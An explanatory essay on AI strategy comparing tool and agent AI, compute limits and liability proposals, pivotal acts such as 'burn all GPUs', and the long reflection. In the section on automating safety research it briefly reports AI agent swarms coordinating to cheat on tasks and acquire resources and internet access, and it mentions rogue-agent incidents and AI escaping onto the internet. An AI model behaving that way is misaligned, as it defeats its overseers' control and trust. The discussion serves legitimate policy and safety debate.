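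He also predicted that services would become superintelligent before anyone built an AGI agent, and that by then such an agent would offer "no compelling value". But he did not think this alone would make the world safe. The services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he thought someone probably would unless others actively prevented it. He admitted that there is "no bright line" between a safe service and an unsafe agent.

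### Which prediction came true?

The leading AI products in late 2026 are general models that work as agents, which supports Gwern's economic argument. In 2023, a contributor to *can we evaluate the tool versus agent agi prediction* already thought Gwern was winning the argument, because developers were turning language models into agents as fast as they could. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises models cheap enough to "run agents 24-7".

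The evidence on intelligence is more mixed. Language models first learn by predicting a fixed body of text that they don't choose, and this has made them far more capable than Gwern's argument would suggest. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only on prediction. But developers now add a stage in which models learn from their own actions. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* reports that the model practised on programming jobs in which it edited files, ran tests, saw them fail and recovered from its mistakes.

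Drexler was right that companies would develop AI separately from using it. The models they sell do not redesign themselves while they work. He was also right that specialised systems can compete. Microsoft reports that its cybersecurity model beats OpenAI's general GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. But specialised models can still be highly autonomous. Microsoft sells this one as an agent for defending whole codebases.

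Drexler's biggest mistake was about generality. He saw little benefit in combining organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations in one system, and found it hard to imagine what such broad generalisation could mean. Today one model can do all three. The making of MAI-Thinking-1 shows both why he expected specialisation and why it did not last. According to *microsoft strikes out on its own*, Microsoft trained one specialist model for science and mathematics, one for coding and tool use, and one mainly for helpfulness and safety, then merged them into a single model.

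Many bounded services exist, but most are general models with instructions and some tools, so their bounds are much weaker than the ones Drexler described. His translator could not run a company because nobody had built it to act. A general model sold as a translator may be able to do many other jobs, and removing the limit may take only a new prompt. Competition therefore threatens even services that work well within their limits, since a customer who wants more autonomy can get it almost immediately.

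But Gwern's argument is mainly about tools, and a task AI is already an agent. People who buy an agent usually want it to finish their job, which does not require it to have its own aims for the distant future. The products of 2026 still take orders, so they are closer to Bostrom's genie than to a sovereign. The danger is that users will gradually loosen a task AI's limits. Each request for approval takes time, so users have a reason to assign longer jobs, grant broader permissions and give fewer instructions, until very little of the original limit is left.

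### Keeping three properties apart

If the market rewards autonomy, limits may have to be set by law. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a rule that does not depend on an exact definition of AGI. It is based on three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). He thinks society can manage systems with a high degree of one or two of these, but should not build any that combine all three at or above the level of the best humans.

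Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" more broadly than usual. It covers AlphaGo, which was highly intelligent but narrow, and self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow. It also covers a general, autonomous personal assistant with modest abilities, and a general, brilliant oracle that only answers questions. The usage is broader because the car and the assistant act without waiting for a person.

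He believes these systems could provide nearly everything people hope to get from AGI, though cures for some diseases would take longer. Like the supporters of task AI, he wants to postpone the choice to build something more like a sovereign rather than rule it out forever. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision, once it understands how to build such a system safely.

The proposal has two main parts. One is a limit on computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. No AI could use more than $10^{27}$ FLOP in total to produce its outputs, including its training, or run at more than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. When Aguirre wrote, no existing system had reached the first limit. The second is roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and would keep an AI from thinking too fast for people to follow. Developers would have to report their use once it reached a hundredth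 of either limit.

The other part is liability for companies that build or run a system with all three properties. They would be responsible for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. Victims could hold every company involved responsible, executives could be personally liable, and a judge could order dangerous work to stop. A developer could escape the strictest rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Aguirre hopes companies would then avoid combining the three properties out of financial self-interest. Licensing, with stricter tests for more capable systems, would come later.

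This would counter Gwern's economic argument. A company that removed the person from the loop would still save time, but it would have to pay for the added risk. The rule would work best where courts could trace the harm and the company could afford the damages. It would do less to deter a company that expected to win everything or go bankrupt, and no court could award damages after a permanent catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks, which is why he also wants licences and limits on computation.

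He also acknowledges weaknesses in those limits. Computation is only a rough guide to what a system can do, and a limit high enough to allow useful products might also allow AGI. A fixed limit would also become looser every year. In image recognition, the computation needed for the same performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this held for the most capable systems, five years of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of $2.5^5 \approx 98$, so about $10^{25}$ FLOP would do what $10^{27}$ does now. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same capabilities.

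A more basic difficulty is that the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre notes that pushing one very far tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. This has already happened with language models. A developer might sell a brilliant general adviser as "passive" and leave customers to add the software that turns it into an agent. Joint liability could cover both the developer and the customer, but only if someone could identify the customer.

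### What became of humanist superintelligence?

Some companies promise limits voluntarily. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) announced that his new superintelligence team at Microsoft would build AI to solve particular problems. The AI would "tend towards the domain specific" and have restrictions on its autonomy. He rejected a race to AGI and said that neither he nor anyone he had met knew how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps improving itself.

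Suleyman's best example was medicine. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that coordinates other AI systems, solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal, while doctors solved about 20 percent. He argued that a series of such systems, each superhuman in one field, would be easier to control than one superhuman at everything.

Another of his examples fits the description less well. He wanted everyone to have an AI companion that would help them learn, think through problems and get things done. Such a companion would have to be general, and it would need considerable autonomy to do work for people.

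Microsoft has since built both kinds of system. It has specialised models for transcription, speech, images, coding and cybersecurity, and its superintelligence team also tunes its models for particular industries, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). But Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that the same team's main release in June was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model. In The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*, Suleyman is quoted citing the model's score of 97 percent on a mathematics exam as a measure of its "general-purpose reasoning abilities". Microsoft expects those abilities to spread to other fields over time.

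In its sales pitch, the company also mentions few restrictions on autonomy and presents agents' ability to work day and night as an advantage. Abhijith's *Really, really nervous* (2026) reports that in November 2026, while Microsoft was bringing agents to Windows 11, Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. The company has also held a public consultation on a code of conduct for its models, announced in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

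None of this clearly breaks Suleyman's promise, because the promise never specified how general or autonomous a system could be, and its phrase "tend towards" allows almost any exception. He also anticipated the pressure on Microsoft, writing in his essay that developers of less safe superintelligence might be able to move faster and operate more freely, and that solving this would take coordination between companies and governments.

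### What enforcement would take

Inspectors need a test to enforce a limit on autonomy or generality, and limiting computation is attractive because it is much easier to count than either. ASML is the only company that makes the machines used to etch the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC makes the vast majority of those chips. Aguirre proposes using this bottleneck to build controls into the hardware. A chip could stop working unless a regulator kept renewing its licence, or connect only to chips in an approved group. Its answer to a signed message could also show roughly where it was. If the answer came back within a thousandth of a second, the chip could be no more than about 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

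These controls would make it hard to train a very large model in secret. They would reveal less about what people did with a model after training, and a company could turn a permitted model into an agent without using much more computation. Regulators would also need to inspect the software and permissions around the model. They would need other countries to agree too, since a developer can move to one without the rule. Aguirre thinks that at least the United States and China would each have to decide against superintelligence and then agree on how to check that the other was complying.

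The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, does much less than this. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans those whose risks it treats as unacceptable. Aguirre objects that the banned systems do not include AGI or superintelligence, so the act does not stop anyone from developing either. The act also exempts military AI, and he considers its enforcement against American companies weak.

Laws also take time. The AI Act took effect about three and a half years after it was proposed. Aguirre expects companies to resist stricter rules, since most of them opposed SB 1047, a California bill that he thought required little of them. He therefore wants legislators to begin with liability, which they could clarify without waiting for detailed technical standards.

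Without stricter laws, a company that limits its own systems gains little time, because others are close behind. In June 2026, Microsoft announced its first flagship reasoning model, which, according to Thurrott, did as well on one coding test as a model Anthropic had released that February. By November, Microsoft was claiming 96 percent of the coding performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the price. Models that anyone can download are even harder to limit, and Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard that can be removed.

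A four-month gap on one coding test gives only a rough estimate of how much time restraint would gain. Followers might slow down if the leader stopped showing them what was possible, but some rivals may be closer behind than Microsoft was. A single company's restraint could still help if it persuaded others or made a law easier to pass. But a careful developer that planned to end the danger with a task AI before someone else released a sovereign might have only a few months to do it.

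## Which tasks would buy time, and who would choose them?

To buy time, a task AI has to change what other developers can do. If a careful developer with a few months' lead used its AI to cure a disease, the next company would still release whatever it had built once those months ran out. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the first developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it, and that later ones will need less and less computing power. He thinks that restraint by every large developer would only delay the problem, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. Building something harmless isn't enough either, because a sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI researchers from destroying the world six months later.

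Wei Dai has compared five ways in which AI safety research might lead to a good outcome, which he calls "success stories". A sovereign could take over the world and pursue human values. A "pivotal tool", meaning an oracle or a task AI, could do one limited but decisive job and then wait for orders. A "corrigible contender" could follow its users' short-term wishes while competing with other AIs. World powers could agree to hold AI back while limited systems cured diseases and improved people's lives. Finally, a project with a small lead could enlarge it with AI research assistants. Dai rates them like this:

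| | Difficulty of making the AI safe | Lead needed over rivals | Needs global coordination | Reliance on people's good judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Very high | High | No | Low |
| Pivotal tool | Medium | High | No | High |
| Corrigible contender | High | None | No | High |
| Agreement with limited AI | Low | None | Yes | Medium |
| Research assistant | Low | Low | No | Medium |

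A pivotal tool and an agreement could both buy time directly, but the tool requires a large lead over rivals and the agreement requires their cooperation. A corrigible contender buys no time, because it only helps its users keep up with rivals, and they would fall behind if they adopted safety measures that made it less capable.

### One use of a minimal AGI

MIRI's 2017 plan relied on a pivotal tool with no more ability than its task required. The developer would have to maintain tight security, keep its research unpublished and have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all the plan's conditions, and it did not intend to build the system itself.

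*Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains two of the vaguer conditions. "Trustworthy command" meant that everyone in charge understood the danger, and that managers without technical training would not object if the technical leaders had to delete the code. A "commitment to the common good" included the humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good. A reader asked whether developers could leave a safety problem unsolved and keep the system too weak for it to matter. The reply was that anyone who relied heavily on this with a first AGI was probably in a very bad position. The system should also fail safely if it turned out far more capable than its builders planned.

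In 2022, Soares responded to people who asked why a small group should have so much control over humanity's future. He would have preferred a competent worldwide collaboration, but without one, he thought the job would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. He thought this group should stop people from destroying the world with AGI but must not use its power to decide anything else. It should then hand the question of what the future should be like to a process that leaves room for moral growth. He asked readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals 2,000 years ago. He also opposed an immediate vote to settle everything, since that would lock in the opinions of people alive today.

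Soares was fairly confident that a group able to do all this would also give up the power. He argued that solving alignment takes unusual competence and sanity, and that people who recognise the temptation to impose their own values are more likely to resist it. But engineering skill is weak evidence of political restraint. It may also be impossible to leave every other question open, because someone has to keep preventing new AGI projects while humanity deliberates, and whoever does so will have power over the deliberation that is supposed to take over from the group.

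MIRI has since given up on this route. In 2024, it recalled that Soares had written in late 2020 that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023, MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its first objective, and under its 2024 communications strategy it aims to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an example of such an agreement for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, but let people keep using current AI applications that are safe. MIRI (2026) still expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

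In Dai's terms, MIRI used to favor the pivotal tool and now favors the agreement with limited AI. It wants governments to end the acute danger without help from a powerful AI.

### Too weak to help or too strong to be safe

Yudkowsky's example of a large enough task is "burn all GPUs". GPUs are the chips used to train and run most large AI models. He does not recommend the task, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. He chose it because all the pivotal acts he knows of are far from politically acceptable. An AGI might do it by designing microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips, but an AGI that could design those could also design machines to kill people.

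Yudkowsky argues that no weaker task would be enough. An AI that is safe only because it is weak can't do much that people can't do without it. People can't currently stop every other AI project, because those who run the projects don't want to stop and are about as capable as those who would stop them. An AI that could overcome this resistance would have to find methods that people are not close to finding, and it would then be too capable for weakness to keep it safe. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its engineers actively maintain it. The developers also couldn't practise the task, because people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all the GPUs. The AI's good behaviour would therefore have to carry over from safe training to a dangerous job it had never done.

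Unlike Armstrong's objection, which was about values, this dilemma would remain even if people made every value judgment for the AI, because the AI would still need dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky also requires very little of the AI's values. He would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal engineering task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, because he expects an AGI built with current techniques to kill everyone.

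Some people hope for an AI that is superhuman in only one respect, such as designing tiny machines, and no better than a person at hacking or manipulating people. Others expect that any AI able to design such machines would already be far better than people at hacking. The general models of 2026 make the hope for a narrow AI look less realistic than it did in 2022.

Using AI for large amounts of ordinary work might be more promising. The MIRI researcher who suggested having an AI build a machine in Antarctica imagined a system that mostly reasoned like a competent software engineer, with only short, controlled bursts of genius. It would outperform people through speed and numbers. But rivals could soon have as many artificial engineers, so this approach might help more with building a machine than with stopping people who resist.

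Yudkowsky's argument also treats other people's resistance as fixed. Governments already have the power to close data centres, but they lack the agreement to do it. He dismisses attempts to build that agreement with weak AI, such as having GPT-4 improve public debate on Twitter, because he doubts that they would stop a determined company in time.

### Does planning a pivotal act make the world less safe?

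In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes an organisation that plans to use its AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It might erase their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, or threaten them until they gave in. Critch thinks the plan would do harm long before the AGI existed. The organisation would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and others would not want to work with it. As it grew, its staff would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Former employees would tell competitors, who would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would take more risks to get AGI first. If the organisation did build AGI, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone could interfere.

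Critch agrees that someone will probably build an unsafe AGI if the world lets every project continue, but he denies that the first company to build a safe one must stop the others by itself. He argues that long before the company builds a safe AGI, it will probably have developed other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who can help regulate AI. He thinks humanity should have ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI escaping onto the internet, but he does not want AI companies to plan or build them.

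Critch developed this idea in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, also from 2022. Many states and companies could each contribute part of an "AI immune system", including a far more secure internet and devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers that appear to be running a rogue AI. No single institution would control the whole change. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer.

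Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that a choice can be "safer" in the sense of being less likely to cause a disaster, without making a disaster less likely to follow. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American regulator's ban on tests reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. In the same way, extra committees might keep a careful AGI project from causing a catastrophe while a careless project overtook it. Bensinger was open to a process with many participants if it proved most likely to succeed. But he wanted people to discuss pivotal acts openly, because he feared that someone would otherwise improvise one at the last minute.

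Another commenter thought that looking for single decisive acts makes people overlook gradual change. Their example was a process with an 80 percent chance of getting 20 percent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it works and each year persuades a fifth of the developers who are still careless, about two of an initial 20 careless developers would be left after ten years ($20 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 2.1$). If two are enough to destroy the world, the process would succeed only if the other 18 could restrain them.

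The main disagreement is over whether outsiders will act in time. One of Critch's critics objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that calling something the UN's job is useless if nobody can persuade the UN to care. Events in 2026 give Critch some support. MIRI describes a worldwide conversation about AI that followed a series of incidents with rogue agents and calls for a possible slowdown from AI companies' chief executives and more than a thousand employees. In September, world leaders at the UN called for limits on the race to superintelligence. But accidents, and not just the demonstrations Critch had hoped for, helped bring this about, and the leaders have not yet enforced any limits. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' words but urged practical solutions. MIRI is now trying to persuade governments, which is closer to Critch's approach than to MIRI's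 own 2017 plan.

### Gentler ways to buy time

A commenter on Critch's essay described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone who could build an all-powerful, aligned AI in a basement would need no political support, while unlimited political power would make the AI unnecessary. Any realistic plan needs some of both. The gentler candidates for a time-buying task use less dangerous AI than a pivotal act would and depend more on cooperation.

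One task is to help countries check that others are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict research. Scher expects it to be hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. A task AI could design tamper-proof sensors for computer chips or search records for signs of hidden training. This is fairly ordinary engineering and gives the AI no power over anyone, but the sensors would cause no delay until governments agreed to install them.

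People who want a halt also disagree about how to get one. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that mainly raise awareness and urge companies to stop on their own. Mowshowitz thinks such campaigns and the push for a global pause complement each other. Neither involves a pivotal act, and a company that stopped alone would fail Yudkowsky's test unless its example changed what others did.

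AI could also automate safety research. One proposed pivotal act is to copy the minds of 50 safety researchers into computers and run them 1,000 times faster. They would do 50,000 researcher-years of work in a year, so even a short lead would allow a lot of thinking. Large teams of AI agents might achieve something similar without copying anyone's mind. However, a careless developer could ignore the findings, and the agents might not be trustworthy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of AI agents that coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

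A limited AI could also make the world harder to destroy. A commenter on Critch's first essay suggested that a safe AI could develop vaccines against new viruses and shut down another AI only if it actually tried to harm many people. This would violate fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance. The commenter later conceded that the careful project might be slow enough for others to overtake it. Defence can also require the same abilities as attack. By March 2026, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos had hacking abilities comparable to a state's, and in April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

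Human intelligence enhancement would improve the people who make the decisions. MIRI suggested in a 2017 note that decision-makers might develop better judgment and reasoning during the stable period, and one reader guessed that MIRI also counted enhancement among the technologies that could end the danger. But if enhancement worked by changing embryos' genes, the first people to benefit would need about 20 years to grow up, which is far longer than any company's lead. Enhancement would therefore be more useful for thinking about final values once something else had made the world safe.

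### How much judgment does each task need?

All these tasks involve value judgments, but some involve far fewer than others, and a computer-checked proof involves hardly any. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People have to make sure that the formal statement in such a proof matches the conjecture, but they don't have to consult human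 values to tell whether the proof is correct.

Although the job was narrow, Claude is a general system that also writes software and carries out errands on the web. Its success at a well-defined task does not show that it would be safe with a less well-defined one. The proof also did not slow other AI projects.

From the least judgment to the most, a rough ranking of the tasks looks like this:

| Task | What people would have to decide |
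|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Whether the formal statement is the one they meant |
| Build tools to verify an agreement | What to measure and how much privacy to give up |
| Develop defensive technology | What to protect first and who may learn about weaknesses |
| Automate safety research | What counts as safe and how much risk is acceptable |
| Enhance human intelligence | Which abilities to improve and who gets the improvement |
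| Stop dangerous AI projects | Which projects are dangerous and what force to use against them |

The order in the middle of the table is debatable, partly because each task includes easier and harder jobs. Proving that a program never leaks a password is close to proving a theorem, while deciding whether an AI is safe enough to release is much closer to the bottom of the table. The tasks most likely to buy time also tend to need more judgment, because stopping other developers means overruling people who disagree, and someone must decide when this is justified.

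A commenter on Dai's comparison gave an example in which a user tells a pivotal tool to give them the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, to disrupt the status quo as little as possible, and to interpret these instructions as the user intends. Which laboratories have to close depends on what counts as "unsafe". Protecting the status quo favours countries and companies that are already ahead, since a ban on new large training runs would let them keep the models they have. If anything is unclear, the user's intentions settle it. Even if the AI asked about each of these points, it could still be limiting some people's freedom on the authority of others.

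These decisions would not settle humanity's final values, and people could try to limit their scope. *Notes on dynamism, power and virtue* recommends minimal boundaries that provide stability without locking in the future, because future people cannot protect themselves today. For AI, this might mean banning one kind of system and letting later generations review the ban.

A small boundary still needs someone with the authority to set it. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive complaining that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence but "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". The same could be said of a pivotal act. If a few developers accepted Yudkowsky's terms, they would be taking on a large risk of a billion deaths on behalf of people who had no say. He would answer that the alternative is worse, but those people might not believe him.

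### The temptation to keep giving orders

Yudkowsky pointed out on Arbital that a task AI can tempt its users every time they use it. Giving it only one job may not remove the temptation. Dai considers a group that has used a task AI to shut down its rivals. The group would still have an extremely powerful system that obeyed orders, and governments would want to take it. Its own act would also have destabilised international politics. The group might need the AI again to protect itself, and then to watch for new projects, and each order could seem necessary to finish the original job.

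Another researcher disputed Dai's view that a pivotal tool relies heavily on people's good judgment. He imagined competent, cautious users whose first act would prevent later trouble. Dai replied that the plan relies on its users just as much when they are assumed to be good. Even well-meaning users could go wrong, since they might gain power faster than their moral understanding could develop. An AI sincerely trying to help could also give them a persuasive but mistaken moral argument.

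In an online debate about obedient AI, one critic estimated that 2 to 4 percent of the people giving the orders would be sociopaths. A more hopeful participant thought only about 1 percent of people lacked so much empathy that they would refuse to share even almost unlimited wealth. If control passed through 20 people chosen at random, the chance of including at least one such person would be 18 percent if the rate were 1 percent, and 46 percent if it were 3 percent. The real risk could be higher, because people who want power are more likely to get it.

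The group could destroy the AI after one use, but it would then need another way to stop new projects. A participant in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* hopes that the first people with an obedient AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits. They would then have the AGI work out how to align a sovereign with human values, and launch the sovereign before a sociopath could take control. An early launch would shorten the period in which someone could misuse the obedient system, but would also give humanity less time to decide what the sovereign should value.

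## What is the long reflection, and could it work?

If a task AI or an international agreement removed the danger, humanity would still have to use the time it had gained. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines humanity as a single person planning ahead and divides the plan into three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then undertake the long reflection, in which people work out what sort of future is best. Finally, it would set about achieving its potential.

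Ord thinks people can act without a complete answer, but that they need to be confident about the broad shape of their goal before each bold step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology. Life and progress would continue in most areas. He suggests the Renaissance as a model, because its intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields.

In interviews in 2018, the philosopher William MacAskill, who has promoted the idea alongside Ord, imagined perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, after reducing the risk of extinction to almost nothing. He pointed out that even Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics, believed slavery was justified, and he expects people today are making mistakes just as bad. AI could help by offering arguments, or even new kinds of experience, but people would judge what was right. MacAskill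 thought it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it.

The online encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years. These lengths seem less strange next to the billions of years that MacAskill thinks humanity might survive. If humanity lasted one billion years, 10,000 years of reflection would take up the same share of its existence as seven hours of an 80-year life, and a million years would correspond to about a month.

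### Would it take a world government?

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubted that humanity could start a long reflection, keep it going or learn much from it. He argued that people could hardly remove every great risk without first making some of the momentous decisions they were supposed to postpone, such as how to govern the world. A global government or a single dominant country would then have to spend thousands of years stopping people from pursuing their own interests. He also asked why humanity would ever want to stop if it could sustain a shared philosophy project for 10,000 years.

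The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that irreversible change is normal and mostly comes from small choices that many people make in similar ways. Nobody voted to organise modern life around the car, for example, but undoing it now would be very expensive. Hanson thought that preventing all such change for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that only a world government could do it.

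He also expected the pause to change the people living through it. After a few generations of discussing values in a static world, many would consider that world proper or even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, such as 90 percent agreement, slightly more than a tenth of the population could keep it going forever.

Stocker's other worry was that moral philosophy may not work in isolation from ordinary life. A later critic explained how this could happen. Competition gives people some reason to think clearly, because businesses that misunderstand the world lose money and armies that misunderstand it lose wars. If a long reflection removed most of this pressure, ideas might spread mainly because they were fun to believe or because people punished anyone who disagreed. Another writer noted that many people discover what they care about by trying to solve urgent problems,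 which would be rare in a safe world.

Some of Hanson's readers replied that people lived in nearly static societies for most of history, so another one might not be so unnatural. They also thought he accepted a future most people would dislike. Hanson has described a society in which computer copies of human minds compete to do nearly all the work. He said he would prefer even an unregulated version of it to a long reflection that never ended. Someone who finds that society horrifying has much more reason to accept an intrusive pause, so the two sides might disagree even if they made the same predictions.

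### Ord's shorter list of things to postpone

Ord replied to Hanson in July 2026, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He called the proposal Hanson attacked a "straw man", since neither he nor MacAskill had ever wanted to ban all new technology until someone proved it safe. Their proposal would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy. People would study each one until they knew the risk was low, found a safer version or concluded that they couldn't avoid it.

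He also rejected a formal process. Philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved people's morals over thousands of years without anyone organising them, and he thinks an official structure might make it easier to get stuck. Ideally, he would give the reflection thousands of years. He puts the upper limit at millions, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable fraction of what it could achieve.

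This is a good answer to the objection that everything would have to stand still. A society that postpones two or three kinds of project can still have new medicines, new music and new political parties, and its philosophers would not be cut off from ordinary life. But the changes Hanson described would also continue. After a thousand years of them, the people who finally made the choice might have values that nobody today would recognise and that no one had deliberately chosen.

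Enforcing even a short list would be difficult for so long. Better methods would weaken a limit on computation like Aguirre's. If the trend he cites held for all of AI, then over 20 years it would cut a job of $10^{27}$ operations to about $10^{19}$, which a single H100 chip could do in about three hours. The trend may well slow, but a ban that had to last for centuries could not depend on counting chips alone. Governments would probably also have to restrict research into better methods, which is closer to what Hanson feared.

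Ord had always pictured the reflection taking place before superintelligence, and he believes MacAskill had too. The alternative is to have a powerful task AI make the world safe first, but Ord sees no need to accept the risk of building one. He says that in an ideally managed world, people would instead use many "narrower and safer tools", such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics. These tools may help less with ethics than with mathematics. A proof checker confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though a general AI had found it, and no existing program can check whether a moral argument is correct.

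### Are people fit to begin?

Ord was responding to Wei Dai, who doubts that time and safety would be enough. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objects that the phrase "long reflection" suggests that people's main problem is a lack of time to think. He thinks people are too flawed to build powerful AI, to supervise it or to serve as the model for its values. They would have to repair themselves first, and they might fail.

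Some of the flaws Dai lists are intellectual. People have no moral theory without serious problems, they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and they don't notice how bad they are. He cites the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of MIRI as cases where people tried to do as much good as possible and trusted their own judgment far too much. Other flaws are social. Dai sees morality as partly a competition for status, in which careful thought usually earns little status. People are also easy to manipulate with flattery, hero worship or plausible philosophy. They also propose partial solutions too confidently, and Dai counts tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI among these.

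Dai's main reason for hope is that people have made progress on these problems over a very long period, for reasons he calls mysterious. If they preserve the conditions that allowed this progress, and give nobody the power to stop it permanently, it may continue until they can justify reshaping the universe.

Ord agreed with much of this and saw the self-correction as part of the long reflection. He would add scientific knowledge, because people need to know what is possible before they choose between futures. He was less sure about Dai's pessimism, and said he didn't quite know how to give a definite meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy.

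Ord and Dai still disagree about when humanity could be secure. Ord would deal with current risks and build good defences against new ones before starting the reflection. Dai argues that security can come only near the end of it. Even with every outside threat removed, people might argue themselves into a mistaken view that they never escape, or become overconfident and end the process early. Either mistake could permanently destroy humanity's potential, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Ord replied that such traps would probably develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He conceded that removing all the traps and only then reflecting is a simplification.

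Dai's point is a problem for the whole plan to postpone the choice of final values. If he is right, a task AI could stop every dangerous project and humanity still wouldn't be safe, because the people doing the reflecting would themselves be a danger. But his argument doesn't favour skipping the reflection, since people with these flaws would presumably choose even worse today.

Both men also rely on past moral progress, and several commenters questioned how much people's values had really changed. One argued that technology had made good behaviour easier and more visible. A rich person in 1526 might have wanted slaves for work that machines do now, and a modern celebrity who behaves badly loses followers. As evidence, the commenter said that most people claim to oppose cruelty to animals but still pay for it. If incentives explain the progress, it could stop or reverse when they change.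 Another commenter was less worried, and thought people don't need major improvements as long as their mistakes stay small enough to survive and correct.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has also proposed a broader idea, viatopia, to guide society through the transition to superintelligence. In *Viatopia* (2026), he defines it as a state of society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". The essay was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager with no career in mind, or to high ground for lost travellers who need to see where they are.

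MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide what a perfect society would look like and aim for it, but most past utopias now look terrible. The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill has more sympathy for this but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arise at once. For example, it doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser.

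His own guidance comes from an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill looks for goods that would be useful to a whole society whatever future it was aiming for. His provisional list is:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
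- the ability to gain from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

He adds conditions that would help a society steer. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. Decisions should help people get what they value, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn.

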